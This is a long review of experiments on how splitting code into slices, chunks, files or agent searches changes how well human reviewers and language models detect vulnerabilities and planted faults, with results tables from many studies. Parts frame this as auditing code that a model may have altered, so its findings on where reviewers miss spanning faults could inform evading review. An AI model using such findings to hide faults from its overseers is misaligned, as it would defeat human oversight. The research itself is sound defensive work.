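The assignment should have used the new name. The developer corrected it soon afterwards and remarked that no test seemed to catch the error. The tool had put this method in a small group with a new method that calls it, apart from the main change. That could well make the error easier to spot, but a reviewer needs only three lines to see it. Grouping helps with a fault like this by removing distractions. To help with a spanning fault, the group must also contain all the lines needed to see the fault.

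The choice of changes also favored grouping, because the experiment used only changes that the tool had divided correctly. The tool failed to divide 24 of the 78 changes correctly. In one case, it separated two new methods that together allowed a program to transpose a mathematical operator, because neither depended on the other and their names weren't similar enough. A reviewer who received only one method might not realize that the other existed.

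Correct groups raised the average score by 1.46 points, and there were 54 correct divisions for every 24 incorrect ones. If the benefit were the same for all 54, the incorrect divisions would have to lower scores by 1.46 × 54 / 24, or 3.3 points, to cancel it, taking the average from 7.94 to about 4.7. A drop that large seems unlikely for questions about understanding, at least while reviewers can still see the other groups. It is much more plausible for finding a fault when the tool has split the evidence between two reviewers. Tao and Kim planned a further experiment with changes deliberately split too finely, which would come closer to measuring that loss.

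Even perfect groups of changed lines can omit evidence that is in unchanged code. If a developer edits only the constant in `policy.py`, the group contains that constant and nothing from `session.py` or `gate.py`.

### What reviewers are told to look for

The wording of the task can matter far more than the differences in these experiments. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed the same Java change online. The change added user registration to a web service, in 160 lines across two classes, and contained two planted vulnerabilities. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

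Every reviewer saw the whole change, but the instructions differed between four groups:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

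Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of finding a vulnerability divided by the chance of missing it. Reviewers who were simply told to look for security problems found 54% of the vulnerabilities, about four and a half times the 12% found by reviewers with no such instruction.

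The checklists made no significant difference, even though each included questions that pointed to the planted vulnerabilities. A modest benefit is still possible. For MD5, the tailored checklist did 7 points better than the plain security instruction, with a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +28. The results may also be biased, because 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, and those who stayed may have been more interested or more able.

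An increase of 42 points would outweigh the effect of most decomposition schemes. Suppose one group is asked to review whole files and finds 12% of the vulnerabilities. Another group is asked to find the security problem in slices. If slicing halves the detection rate, the second group finds about 27%, instead of the 54% it would have found in whole files with the same request. The experimenter would calculate a retention of more than 200% for a scheme that loses half of the detections.

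All groups in a splitting experiment need the same instructions, including the same hints about how many faults to expect and the same definition of a vulnerability. Slices can introduce extra hints, because a heading such as "code that reaches this database query" prompts reviewers to think about the query. The experimenter can give the same hint to reviewers who see the whole file, for instance by marking the query, and test the hint's effect separately.

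One reviewer who was told to look for security problems but missed the MD5 vulnerability explained that they had expected that "this could be configured in another part of the software". Some reviewers without the security instruction thought that detecting it was someone else's responsibility. Splitting a codebase gives reviewers many more opportunities to make such assumptions, because most of the program is outside the part they see. Experimenters should therefore tell reviewers whether other people are reviewing the remaining parts, and whether to report assumptions they can't check.

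Beliefs about the origin of code can also influence reviewers. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci asked people to judge security patches from automatic repair tools. Participants recognized wrong patches more easily than correct ones. When they learned which patches came from a tool designed for security, significantly more participants switched to those patches, whether or not the patches were correct. Telling only some reviewers that a model wrote the code could similarly distort the comparison in an experiment with model-written faults.

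This study is about choosing repairs, so it doesn't show how splitting affects people who review machine-written code. The human auditors in ASMR-Bench examined code that a model had altered, but they had the whole codebase and help from a model.

### Which comparison each study made

The studies differ too much to average their results into a single figure for how much detection human reviewers retain when code is split. Only two compare detection in smaller parts with detection in a fuller view, and neither identifies a set of faults whose evidence spans several files. No study in the table compares slices, clusters and whole files on the same faults.

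| Study | What reviewers saw | Where the evidence lay | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papotti, Tuma and Massacci | Slices within one method, or original files | In the file shown | 236 master's students | More students found something in slices |
| Di Biase and colleagues | Two pull requests or one, with the project open | Somewhere in a seven-file change; extent not recorded | 28 developers and students | 17 defects found against 20; 1 false alarm against 6 |
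| Tao and Kim | Changed lines grouped by a tool, or listed by file | Questions were mostly about understanding | 18 students | Average score of 9.40 against 7.94 |
| Barnett and colleagues | Their own changes, grouped by a tool | No search for faults | 20 developers | 16 agreed with the groups |
| Braz and colleagues | The same whole change, with different instructions | Within a two-class change | 150 people, mostly engineers | 54% found with a security instruction against 12% without |

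## Experiments with language models on slices, chunks and whole files

Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, researchers have given models the same vulnerabilities in many arrangements of code. Models usually detected more of them when given shorter inputs that still contained the evidence. In most tests, researchers ensured that the evidence was present, either by using faults within one file or by choosing the code after someone had found the bug. These tests are therefore better evidence about the harm of showing a model too much code than about the harm of showing it too little.

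### One vulnerability moved through a file

Sovrano and colleagues tested six models, the newest being GPT-4o, on their 794 vulnerable files and the repaired version of each. Each vulnerable file had one of three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, SQL injection (where an attacker's text runs as part of a database command) or path traversal (where an attacker's text leads the program to a file outside the permitted folder). The prompt named the weakness to look for and asked the model to answer yes or no and give one faulty line. An answer counted as a detection if the developers had changed that line in their repair.

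On whole files, the models detected between 18% and 60% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the model and the type of weakness. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest rate, on path traversal, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 100 of the 105 repaired files as vulnerable. Because it flagged nearly every file, its detection rate mostly reflects how often it picked the right line.

The models did worse on long files and on vulnerabilities far from the top of the file. Long files differ from short ones in other ways, so Sovrano's team ran a more controlled experiment. They took five vulnerabilities of each type and put the faulty lines of each in a function of about 500 characters. They then moved each function, 500 characters at a time, through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, filling the rest with other code from the same file or project. This produced 530 files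 per type, and they ran each model on every file five times.

Detection fell as the files grew and as the function moved further down the file, and position had the stronger effect. In the two longer sizes, the models' wrong answers clustered in the first 6,000 characters, while in the shorter files they were spread more evenly. The models also tended to miss vulnerabilities near the end of the longer files, which Sovrano and colleagues call being "lost in the end". They suggest that the models learned to look near the top because real vulnerabilities are often in the first 10,000 characters of a file.

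The answer format may also have contributed. A long file contains more lines that look suspicious, and a model that nearly always answers yes may name the first one it reaches. It would then miss a vulnerability near the end, even one it could have recognized. Asking for every suspicious line, with a confidence for each, would help separate the two explanations.

### Cutting the same files into chunks

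The team also cut the 794 original files into blocks of at most 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, without splitting any line. With the best block size for each model and weakness, recall rose by an average of more than 37% in relative terms. Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and weakness, recall went from about 38% to 51%.

| Weakness | Found in whole files, average of six models | Found in chunks of the best size | Best sizes, in characters |
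|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 47% | 56% | 500 to 6,500 |
| SQL injection | 45% | 60% | 500 to 1,500 |
| Cross-site scripting | 23% | 37% | 500 for five models, 1,500 for one |

The measured gain is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of four chunk sizes on the same files they used to measure it. Chunking also gives the model more guesses. A file of 8,500 characters makes at least 17 chunks of 500, so the model can name 17 lines instead of one. It gets credit for naming the changed line even if the rest of the evidence is in another chunk. A fairer comparison would let the model name as many lines when it reads the whole file.

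The extra answers came with more false alarms, most of which Sovrano and colleagues trace to missing context. All the models flagged a line that built a database command from `user_input`, but the code that made the input safe was in a different chunk. Splitting code can therefore hide evidence that it is safe as well as evidence that it is faulty. These false alarms add up over the many chunks of a codebase.

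The two strongest models detected path traversal best when given the largest chunks, which suggests that detecting this weakness requires more surrounding code. But every repair in the collection changed a single source file, so the results can't be used to predict how chunking affects the detection of faults that span files.

### Position and length in newer models

Newer models have different weaknesses in long inputs. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes tests that placed reasoning problems at different points in a long text. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved at least 96% of the problems at the end, but only 8% of those in the middle of a 64,000-token input. With neutral text of the same length, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. DeepSeek-V3.2 had no trouble when the surrounding problems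 included solutions, but lost 22 points in the middle when they didn't. A test that uses only one kind of surrounding text can miss such a weakness.

The pattern may also depend on how much of a model's context window the input fills, the window being the most text the model can take in at once. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), models do worst on information in the middle when the input fills up to about half the window. Closer to the limit, they do best on information near the end. The results on the vulnerable files match neither pattern. The longest files filled most of Llama 3's window and about a twentieth of GPT-4's, yet both models tended to miss vulnerabilities near the end. This may be because picking out a vulnerable line among similar code is a different task from retrieving a fact.

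A vulnerability's position seems to matter little in small units of code. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, found that position within a function had no significant effect and that models did better on longer functions.

The effect of length is harder to isolate because longer inputs usually contain more of the evidence too. In *Trace Gadgets*, Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) kept the evidence constant by asking seven models what a function would return for a given input, then adding more and more unrelated functions to the prompt. Phi-4, a small model, went from over 70% correct to around 10%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 lost little accuracy. Stronger models thus seem to be less affected by irrelevant code, which would favor larger units. However, unrelated functions are probably easier to ignore than real code that resembles the fault.

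It would be sensible to spread planted faults evenly from the top to the bottom of the units. If most were near the top of long files, whole-file review would look better than it is.

### Four amounts of context around a change

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, used real faults from a short-video company. They traced 45 faults that had cost the company money back to the changes that introduced them. On average, such a change edited eight C++ files and added 417 lines. The team gave a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters one of four views of each change:

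- the changed lines alone
- the smallest function that contains the changes
- "left flow", which traces the variables that the change assigns to
- "full flow", which also traces the values it uses and adds the signatures of the functions it calls, meaning their names and parameters but not their code

Before filtering, the model found more faults each time it was given more context. But on average at least 94% of its comments on a change were unrelated to the known fault. The system therefore had the model score each comment on whether it was trivial, whether the problem was real, and how serious the problem was. It dropped comments that scored poorly on the first two and ranked the rest by seriousness.

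| Comments kept | Changed lines | Whole function | Left flow | Full flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.7% | 31.9% | 37.0% | 39.3% |
| Those that passed the first filter | 17.0% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| The five most serious | 14.8% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| The three most serious | 11.1% | 8.1% | 17.8% | 13.3% |

The percentages are averages over three runs. Full flow starts slightly ahead of left flow and ends behind it, while the whole function drops from third place to last. Lu and colleagues suggest that full flow's longer input distracts the model. That is possible, but full flow and left flow differ by only two faults out of 45 at the bottom of the table.

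The advantage of both flow views over the other two is more convincing because it holds at every stage. The first filter removed about 30% of the correct detections from the whole-function view and 10% from left flow. This is probably because a model that can't see where a pointer gets its value can only comment that the pointer might be null. It could write the same comment about many safe pointers, which leaves the filter little basis for keeping the correct one. The whole-function view took the longest to run because it added the most text, so the flow views did better because of which lines they included, not how many.

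With almost every view, the models caught some faults that they missed with the others. They found 4 of the 12 logic errors and 1 of the 31 security errors with the whole-function view, compared with 1 logic error and 8 security errors with left flow. The security errors include null pointers and reads past the end of an array. These counts are from the complete process, which also merged comments from three reviewing models and checked them again. Following a variable from its creation to its use can expose a missing check, but a reviewer may need to read the whole function and understand its purpose to spot a logic error.

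Some of these differences could be due to chance. With the changed lines alone, the model found between 8 and 13 faults per run, so a fault it found with only one view might have turned up with another view on the next run. Lu and colleagues propose combining several kinds of slice. To show that this works, they would have to compare it with repeated runs of the best single view at the same cost. Using three reviewing models instead of one raised left flow's score from 26.7% to 31.1% without any new slices.

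The experiment didn't include complete files or the code of called functions. For the 42-day session limit, full flow from the comparison would show that `gate.py` calls `session_age(session)`, but not that the function returns seconds. The model missed 60% of the 45 faults even with the best view, and because nobody recorded the faults' evidence spans, it isn't clear how often that view contained the evidence.

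Adding context can also make models find fewer issues. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. When the contents of the files were added, the models found far fewer of the issues that depend on context, which are the ones that extra code should help with. Kumar attributes this to the length of the input. However, all eight models did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the change and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt containing richer information. A difference of 500 tokens is small for these models, so the kind of material may have mattered more than the amount.

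*AACR-Bench* (2026) supports that reading. When a keyword search chose the extra code, that code was often unrelated to the problem in the change. The models then did about as well as with no extra code, and reliably caught only things like spelling mistakes and style violations. The alternative is to let a model request more code as it finds possible problems, as the agents in *DREA* (2026) do.

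### How two detectors build slices across functions

Lu's slices start from changed lines. A team examining old code has none, so it needs a tool to find other starting points.

In *LLMxCPG*, one language model reads the code and writes a query for a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax with its control flow and dependences. The query might look for a path from a length in a received packet to the call that uses that length to fill a buffer. The system then takes a backward slice from the matched path and all the variables on its lines, following calls into other functions. In one example, this reduced an 85-line function to 18 lines. A second model reads only the slice and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

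Mächtle's trace gadgets go further by separating the paths through a program. Their tool works on compiled Java web applications, but the idea is easy to show in Python:

```python
def rename(request):
    if "name" in request:
        name = request["name"]
    else:
        name = "guest"
    log("updating")
    database.run("UPDATE users SET name = '" + name + "'")
```

An ordinary slice from the last line drops the logging but keeps both branches. The trace-gadget tool makes two short functions instead. In one, the name comes from the request, so an attacker can insert a database command. In the other, the name is always "guest", which is harmless. If the path runs through several functions or classes, the tool merges the relevant statements into one function.

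This makes the code easier to read, but it also removes information. Compiled code has no comments, and the tool replaces the original variable names with `v1`, `v2` and so on. In the online shop that confused grams with kilograms, a reviewer could lose the names that reveal the units. The tool also starts from a list of dangerous statements, so it would miss the session limit.

*LLMxCPG* mostly compares its detector with older, much smaller ones. On SVEN, a collection of individual functions, it classified 60% correctly, compared with 51% for the best older detector. It caught 95% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) implies that it also flagged about 75% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best older detector. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have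 scored 0.67.

Such comparisons mix the effect of slicing with the effect of a better model. Older detectors may also have read only part of the code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer, a limit that cuts off many vulnerable functions. *Antaeus* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, comparing its system with the same models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, when they read each function alone.

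A more useful test in *LLMxCPG* gives the same classifier either the slices or the full code:

| Collection | Correct on full code | Correct on slices |
|---|---|---|
| FormAI, programs written by language models | 67.6% | 81.5% |
| PrimeVul, real functions | 48.8% | 72.5% |
| SVEN, real functions | 50.8% | 60.2% |

The classifier performs better on slices than on full code in every comparison, but its developers had trained it on slices, so full code differed from its training data. Testing a second classifier trained on full code would show how much of the gap comes from slicing itself.

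On 120 samples from real projects, with code in several functions and files, the system was right 63% of the time. The researchers didn't compare this with results on full code, so we can't tell whether slicing helped or hurt. The first model has to read the code before anyone can slice it, and its limit was 32,000 tokens, so a large codebase would have to be split before anyone could decide where to slice it. In a further test on vulnerabilities published in 2025, the researchers had to leave out 24 of 81 suitable cases because the files were too long.

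The choice of starting point caused many of the errors. Three security experts reviewed the queries behind 25 wrong classifications. Ten queries targeted a different kind of vulnerability, and eight left out context that the second model needed.

Mächtle and colleagues compared three kinds of input for the same model more directly, using SQL injection cases from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small test programs. They also tried two of the inputs with VulDeePecker, an older detector that they trained separately on each:

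| Model | Input | Vulnerable cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single functions | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary slices | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Trace gadgets | 95% | 62% |
| VulDeePecker | Ordinary slices | 96% | 93% |
| VulDeePecker | Trace gadgets | 84% | 68% |

A reviewer who flags everything provides no information, so trace gadgets clearly helped GPT-4o. But in many of the test programs, the attacker's text never reaches the dangerous statement. Tracing each path exposes this, so the program analysis may have done part of the reviewer's work. In a sample of real applications, the tool failed to produce any gadgets for about 11% of the places where a web request enters the program, mostly because it ran out of time or met an unsupported instruction. An experimenter should count a fault planted in such a place as missed. Mächtle and colleagues warn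 that the method isn't designed to catch vulnerabilities planted on purpose.

### Choosing the code after finding the bug

Heelan tested o3 on two selections of code containing a known bug in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, which can use the memory holding a user's details after freeing it. The narrow selection contained the code that receives requests and the code for one command, session setup, including three levels of function calls, about 3,300 lines in total. The wider selection contained the code for every command, about 12,000 lines. The model found the bug in 8 of 100 runs on the narrow selection and 1 of 100 on the wider one.

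A gap that large would be unlikely if the two selections were equally good (p = 0.035 by Fisher's exact test). But all 200 runs concern one bug, so they can't show how often narrowing helps with others. The narrow selection followed a rule that an automatic tool could apply to every command, as Heelan wanted, but Heelan set the depth at three calls knowing that this bug required it. Two levels would have left out some of the evidence, and a fourth would have added unnecessary code.

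The comparison also leaves out the tokens needed to search the other commands. The wide selection took about 100,000 tokens and the narrow one 27,000, so one wide run uses as many tokens as nearly four narrow ones. Suppose the server had 20 commands of similar size. A team that didn't know where the bug was could then examine fewer than a fifth of them with the tokens used by one wide run. Its chance of finding the bug would be about 1.5%, compared with 1% for the wide run, so almost all of the eightfold advantage would be gone.

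In the reports from the wide selection, Heelan also found a second, previously unknown vulnerability, in the command that logs a user off. The narrow selection centered on session setup. The bug occurs when two connections share a session and one logs off while the other is still using it. A slicer that follows each thread separately could miss this interaction.

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a similar comparison in April 2026 with then-current models. It used two known bugs, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD, and gave each model either the whole file or just the vulnerable function, eight times each. The table counts runs whose main finding was largely right, which meant it had to identify at least two of the three conditions behind the OpenBSD bug, or the rounding step that gets around a length check in FreeBSD.

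| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Together, the three models succeeded in 2 of 48 runs on whole files and 30 of 48 on functions. The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap. On the FreeBSD file, Opus named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after presenting a different bug. The models also had a single prompt and no tools, whereas Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already found both bugs by working through files as an agent.

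Semgrep concludes that a scanning tool should choose promising functions for the model to examine. That may be good advice, but the company picked these functions itself because they contained the bugs, and it didn't measure how many harmless functions a tool would also have chosen.

Fort gave the models even more help with the FreeBSD function, explaining in the prompt that it handles data from the network and that an incoming packet sets one of the lengths. Those facts are part of the evidence, and a reviewer with only the function would have to guess them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the models in these tests knew which code to look at and had hints about what was wrong with it. Fort accepts that the tests don't show that such models could find the bugs by themselves.

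Fort's company, AISLE, later ran the missing experiment. In *System Over Model*, small models scanned a whole codebase without being told where to look, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed new bugs that they found. This shows that cheap models can find real bugs in unselected code, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Planted faults would provide one if the experimenter fixed the rule for selecting code before planting them, applied it to the entire codebase, and counted the cost and false alarms from every unit.

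## Experiments with repository-wide context and searching agents

When code is split into slices or chunks, the model sees only what was selected in advance, which may leave out part of the evidence. To supply the rest, a team can add code from the surrounding functions and files or let the model search the repository. Several studies from 2026 tested these approaches. Adding neighboring code by a fixed rule often had no effect or made detection worse, and agents that searched freely left much of the code unread. Detection improved most clearly with systems that started with one function and gathered specific evidence about it.

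### Adding callers and callees

The April 2026 experiment by Lira and colleagues tested four inexpensive models on vulnerable functions from C, C++ and Python projects. The table compares each model's detection rate on functions shown alone with its rate on the same functions shown with their callees (the functions they call) or their callers (the functions that call them):

| Model | Alone, then with callees | Alone, then with callers |
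|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99%, 98% | 97%, 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100%, 96% | 99%, 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90%, 84% | 88%, 77% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74%, 54% | 71%, 69% |

The study made 12 paired comparisons, and three were significant after correction. GPT-4.1 Mini did worse with callees than with the function alone, GPT-5 Mini did worse with callers than with the function alone, and GPT-4.1 Mini did better with callers than with callees. The paper says that all three results favor less context, but the third compares two kinds of added code of similar length.

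The extra code did expose a few vulnerabilities. The published test statistics imply that adding callees made GPT-4.1 Mini catch 5 functions it had missed, but miss 52 it had caught. They also imply that adding callers made GPT-5 Mini catch 7 it had missed, but miss 30 it had caught.

This is a weak test of whether context restores detection, because two of the models already flagged nearly every function without it. The researchers looked up callers and callees but didn't check whether each vulnerability depended on them. The collection also had no safe functions, so a model that became more selective about what it flagged could only score worse. For example, seeing a caller that checks its input might lead a model to clear many safe functions correctly and a few vulnerable ones by mistake, but the study would count only the mistakes.

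The models also explained the vulnerabilities well from the function alone, and 94% of the 986 explanations received full marks for correctness. The models may have remembered some of these public vulnerabilities, or guessed correctly without seeing all the evidence. In one case from the Git library libgit2, a function reports success while returning a null pointer, and its caller in another file uses the pointer without checking it. A model that sees only the first function can suspect this bug but can't confirm that the caller skips the check.

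### Selecting and interpreting the extra code

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li et al., February 2026) tested a more selective method, CPRVul, on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe C and C++ functions, so guessing would be right half the time. CPRVul first collects a function's callers, callees and global variables. GPT-4.1 then writes a short security profile of each, noting for instance that a caller passes on unchecked data from the network. It also scores each item's relevance, and CPRVul keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit.

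The second step trains a version of Qwen2.5-Coder to reason about this material. GPT-4.1 receives the repair and the public description of a vulnerability and explains why the old code was dangerous or the new code is safe. The Qwen model is trained on these explanations. During testing, the Qwen model receives only the function and the selected context.

| Accuracy | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
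|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| UniXcoder, raw context added | 54.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| UniXcoder, selected context added | 55.3% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| CPRVul without reasoning training | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| CPRVul without context selection | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Complete CPRVul | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |

UniXcoder is an older, much smaller model, and its input held only 1,024 tokens of function and context combined, so its results are a poor guide to how current models handle raw context. Selecting the context didn't help it either. Within CPRVul, context selection added 1.6 to 2.4 points, while reasoning training added 12.5 to 21.4.

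Even the smaller figure may not measure how much seeing other functions helps. Li and colleagues say that selection keeps redundant and noisy context out of the reasoning model's input, so the version without selection apparently still received raw code from other functions. To isolate the effect of outside code, they would have needed to train and test the same reasoning model on each function alone.

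The effect of added context may depend on the type of vulnerability. For one group of access-control flaws in PrimeVul, accuracy rose from 52% with UniXcoder to 79% with CPRVul, perhaps because the relevant checks are often in callers. For double frees in TitanVul, where a program releases the same memory twice, accuracy fell from 69% to 62%. Finding double frees requires working out the order of events, which a list of relevant functions doesn't supply. But the first group has only 48 functions and the second 29, and the comparison changes the model as well as the context.

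### A planner and an explorer

Both of these studies choose the extra code before the model has formed a suspicion. An agent can form one first and then look for evidence. *DREA* illustrates why this might help with a flaw in software that manages draft records. In simplified form, the repair was:

```diff
 def publish(self, id_, identity):
-    self.require_permission(identity, "publish")
     draft = self.load_draft(id_)
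+    self.require_permission(identity, "publish", record=draft)
```

The old version checks only whether this user may publish in general, not whether they may publish this draft. The function looks safe because it includes a permission check. Elsewhere in the repository, the methods that read, edit and delete drafts all pass the draft to the check, and the default policy lets any user publish. A reviewer needs those facts to see that anyone could publish someone else's draft.

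DREA divides the work between two models. The planner generates a hypothesis about a possible vulnerability and requests evidence, such as how similar methods check permissions. The explorer, a smaller model running locally, can list folders, find files, search text and read code. It returns what it finds but doesn't classify the function as vulnerable or safe. The planner then revises its hypothesis and requests more evidence, typically for about ten rounds.

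The test set, RepoPairBench, contains 100 Python vulnerabilities made public between 2021 and 2025. Each has the vulnerable function, the repaired function and a copy of the repository from the same point in its history. A pair counts as correct only if the system flags the first function and clears the second. In the table, each cell gives the result for the function alone and then for DREA, out of 100:

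| Planner | Vulnerable functions flagged | Flagged with the right explanation | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39, 80 | 23, 36 | 32, 45 | 19, 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54, 59 | 29, 32 | 43, 38 | 26, 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42, 53 | 31, 36 | 25, 28 | 21, 30 |

Searching helped all three planners, and it reduced false alarms for one of them. The gain looks smaller when the explanation must also be right. With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 41 more vulnerable functions, but the number it flagged with the right explanation rose by only 13.

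GPT-4.1 judged the explanations against the public description and the repair. To pass, an explanation had to give the right type of vulnerability, location, cause and method of attack. An explanation that described a different vulnerability failed, even if that vulnerability was real. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 96% and 94% of them.

For DeepSeek, *DREA* also compares four ways of supplying code for the same 100 pairs:

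| What the model had | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs correct | Tokens per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function alone | 39 | 32 | 19 | 3,000 |
| The whole file | 57 | 41 | 26 | 20,000 |
| One agent that searches and judges | 73 | 64 | 24 | 442,000 |
| Planner and explorer | 80 | 45 | 42 | 1,398,000 |

With the whole file as the reference, retention is 68% for the function alone and 140% for DREA. The single agent could use the same search tools as DREA's explorer but got no more pairs right than the whole-file reviewer. One likely reason is that raw code from its searches filled its input, while DREA's planner saw only a summary. But the single agent also used one model for both planning and exploring, which may explain some of the difference.

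DREA and whole-file review weren't compared at equal effort. DREA processed about 70 times as many tokens, though the cheap explorer handled 94% of them. The planner alone processed about as many tokens as four whole-file reviews, and the study didn't test whether repeating whole-file reviews would close the gap.

DREA received the suspicious function's name and file at the start, so it did not have to find the function itself. The results therefore show how well an agent gathers evidence about a function that someone has already identified. A team reviewing a whole codebase would have to run DREA on every function or find a way to choose among them.

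Agents can also combine searching with slicing. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes tools that let a model request a program slice from a suspicious call. The model can choose the slicing criterion during the review, but it still has to identify the suspicious call first.

### Why agents missed code that a list covered

*Antaeus* tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in a repository without being told where they were. It used 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a known flaw that either exposed information or failed to control access. One flaw was in libvirt, which manages virtual machines. A function that sets how long to wait for replies lacked the usual check that rejects read-only users, so they could set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. Because the flaw is a missing check rather than incorrect code, the evidence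 for it is in similar functions that include the check.

The Antaeus system first uses keywords to discard code that is unlikely to affect security. An agent then ranks the remaining functions using their names, their parameters and the names of the functions they call. These steps reduced about 187,000 possible checks to 6,112, counting a separate pass for each of the two types of flaw. The shorter list contained all 35 vulnerable functions, but with so few, the true miss rate could be as high as 8%.

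A model then examines every function on the list. It also receives the callees, constants and type definitions that the function uses, along with a summary of the repository that describes who can use the program, what it must protect and where outside data enters. The model lists each sensitive operation and the conditions that would make it safe. Finally, the system drops warnings that recur for many similar operations in the same repository, assuming they reflect the project's normal practice. This removed about a quarter of the false alarms and no correct findings, though it could hide a real flaw that developers had repeated throughout the repository.

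The headline results count a vulnerability if any of three runs found and explained it. The published results for each repository also give the average for a single run:

| Method and model | Found in at least one of three runs | Average per run | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Listed functions alone, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Agent given the list, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
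| Agent searching freely, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Agent given the list, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |
| Agent searching freely, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Antaeus, GPT-5.4 | 14 | 12.7 | 3,606 |
| Listed functions alone, GPT-5.4 | 8 | 6.3 | 5,516 |

Antaeus's strongest competitor, an agent given Antaeus's list of functions, found 13 of the 35 vulnerabilities. Agents without the list found at most seven, and OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.4, found none with or without it. The agents trailed Antaeus by more on average, because they tended to find different vulnerabilities in each run. In a typical run with Opus 4.7, examining each listed function in isolation revealed slightly more vulnerabilities than giving an agent the list and access to the entire repository.

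*Antaeus* attributes this to coverage. The agents chose what to read and stopped after part of the code, even when they had the list. Function-by-function review makes a separate call for each function, so the model can't skip any. Newer agents may search more thoroughly, but an experimenter can't assume that an agent has read all the code it could open.

Antaeus's extra detections come with many false alarms to check. The paper reports 87 false alarms per confirmed vulnerability, but that figure divides the false alarms in an average run by the vulnerabilities found in any of three runs. Using the average for both gives about 100 false alarms per vulnerability, compared with 60 for Opus 4.8 searching freely. Some of these false alarms may be real flaws that nobody had recorded.

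Antaeus's higher detection rate doesn't seem to come from spending more on models. With Opus 4.7, Antaeus cost about $530 across the repositories and the free search cost about $290. Three free searches together found only five vulnerabilities, though they would have cost more than one Antaeus run.

Memorization is also an unlikely explanation. Antaeus with Opus 4.7 found four of the seven flaws that became public after the models' training data ended and 16 of the 28 older ones, which is 57% in both cases.

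### Context for reviewing changes

*AACR-Bench* covers ordinary code review, with 200 pull requests in ten languages and 1,505 comments that engineers confirmed as correct. The engineers also recorded how much code a reviewer would need to see to make each comment. Half of the comments needed only the changed lines, a third needed the rest of the file, and 15% needed something from elsewhere in the repository. This record is close to an evidence span, which few other studies provide.

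Five models reviewed the changes alone, and then with three pieces of code chosen by keyword search or by a model that measures similarity of meaning. Averaged over the five models, the detection rates were:

| What the comment requires | Comments | Change alone | With keyword search | With similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 754 | 40% | 39% | 39% |
| The whole file | 518 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
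| The repository | 233 | 31% | 30% | 30% |

Neither search improved detection of the issues that depend on the repository, perhaps because the code that exposes a fault may not resemble the change. For example, a comparison with a time limit may share no words with the function that determines the time unit.

Models found 31% of these issues without any repository code, but they always received the pull request's title and description, which the engineers counted as repository context. Models also wrote most of the comments in the collection, which the engineers then checked. All five models under test contributed comments, so the collection probably underrepresents issues that models tend to miss.

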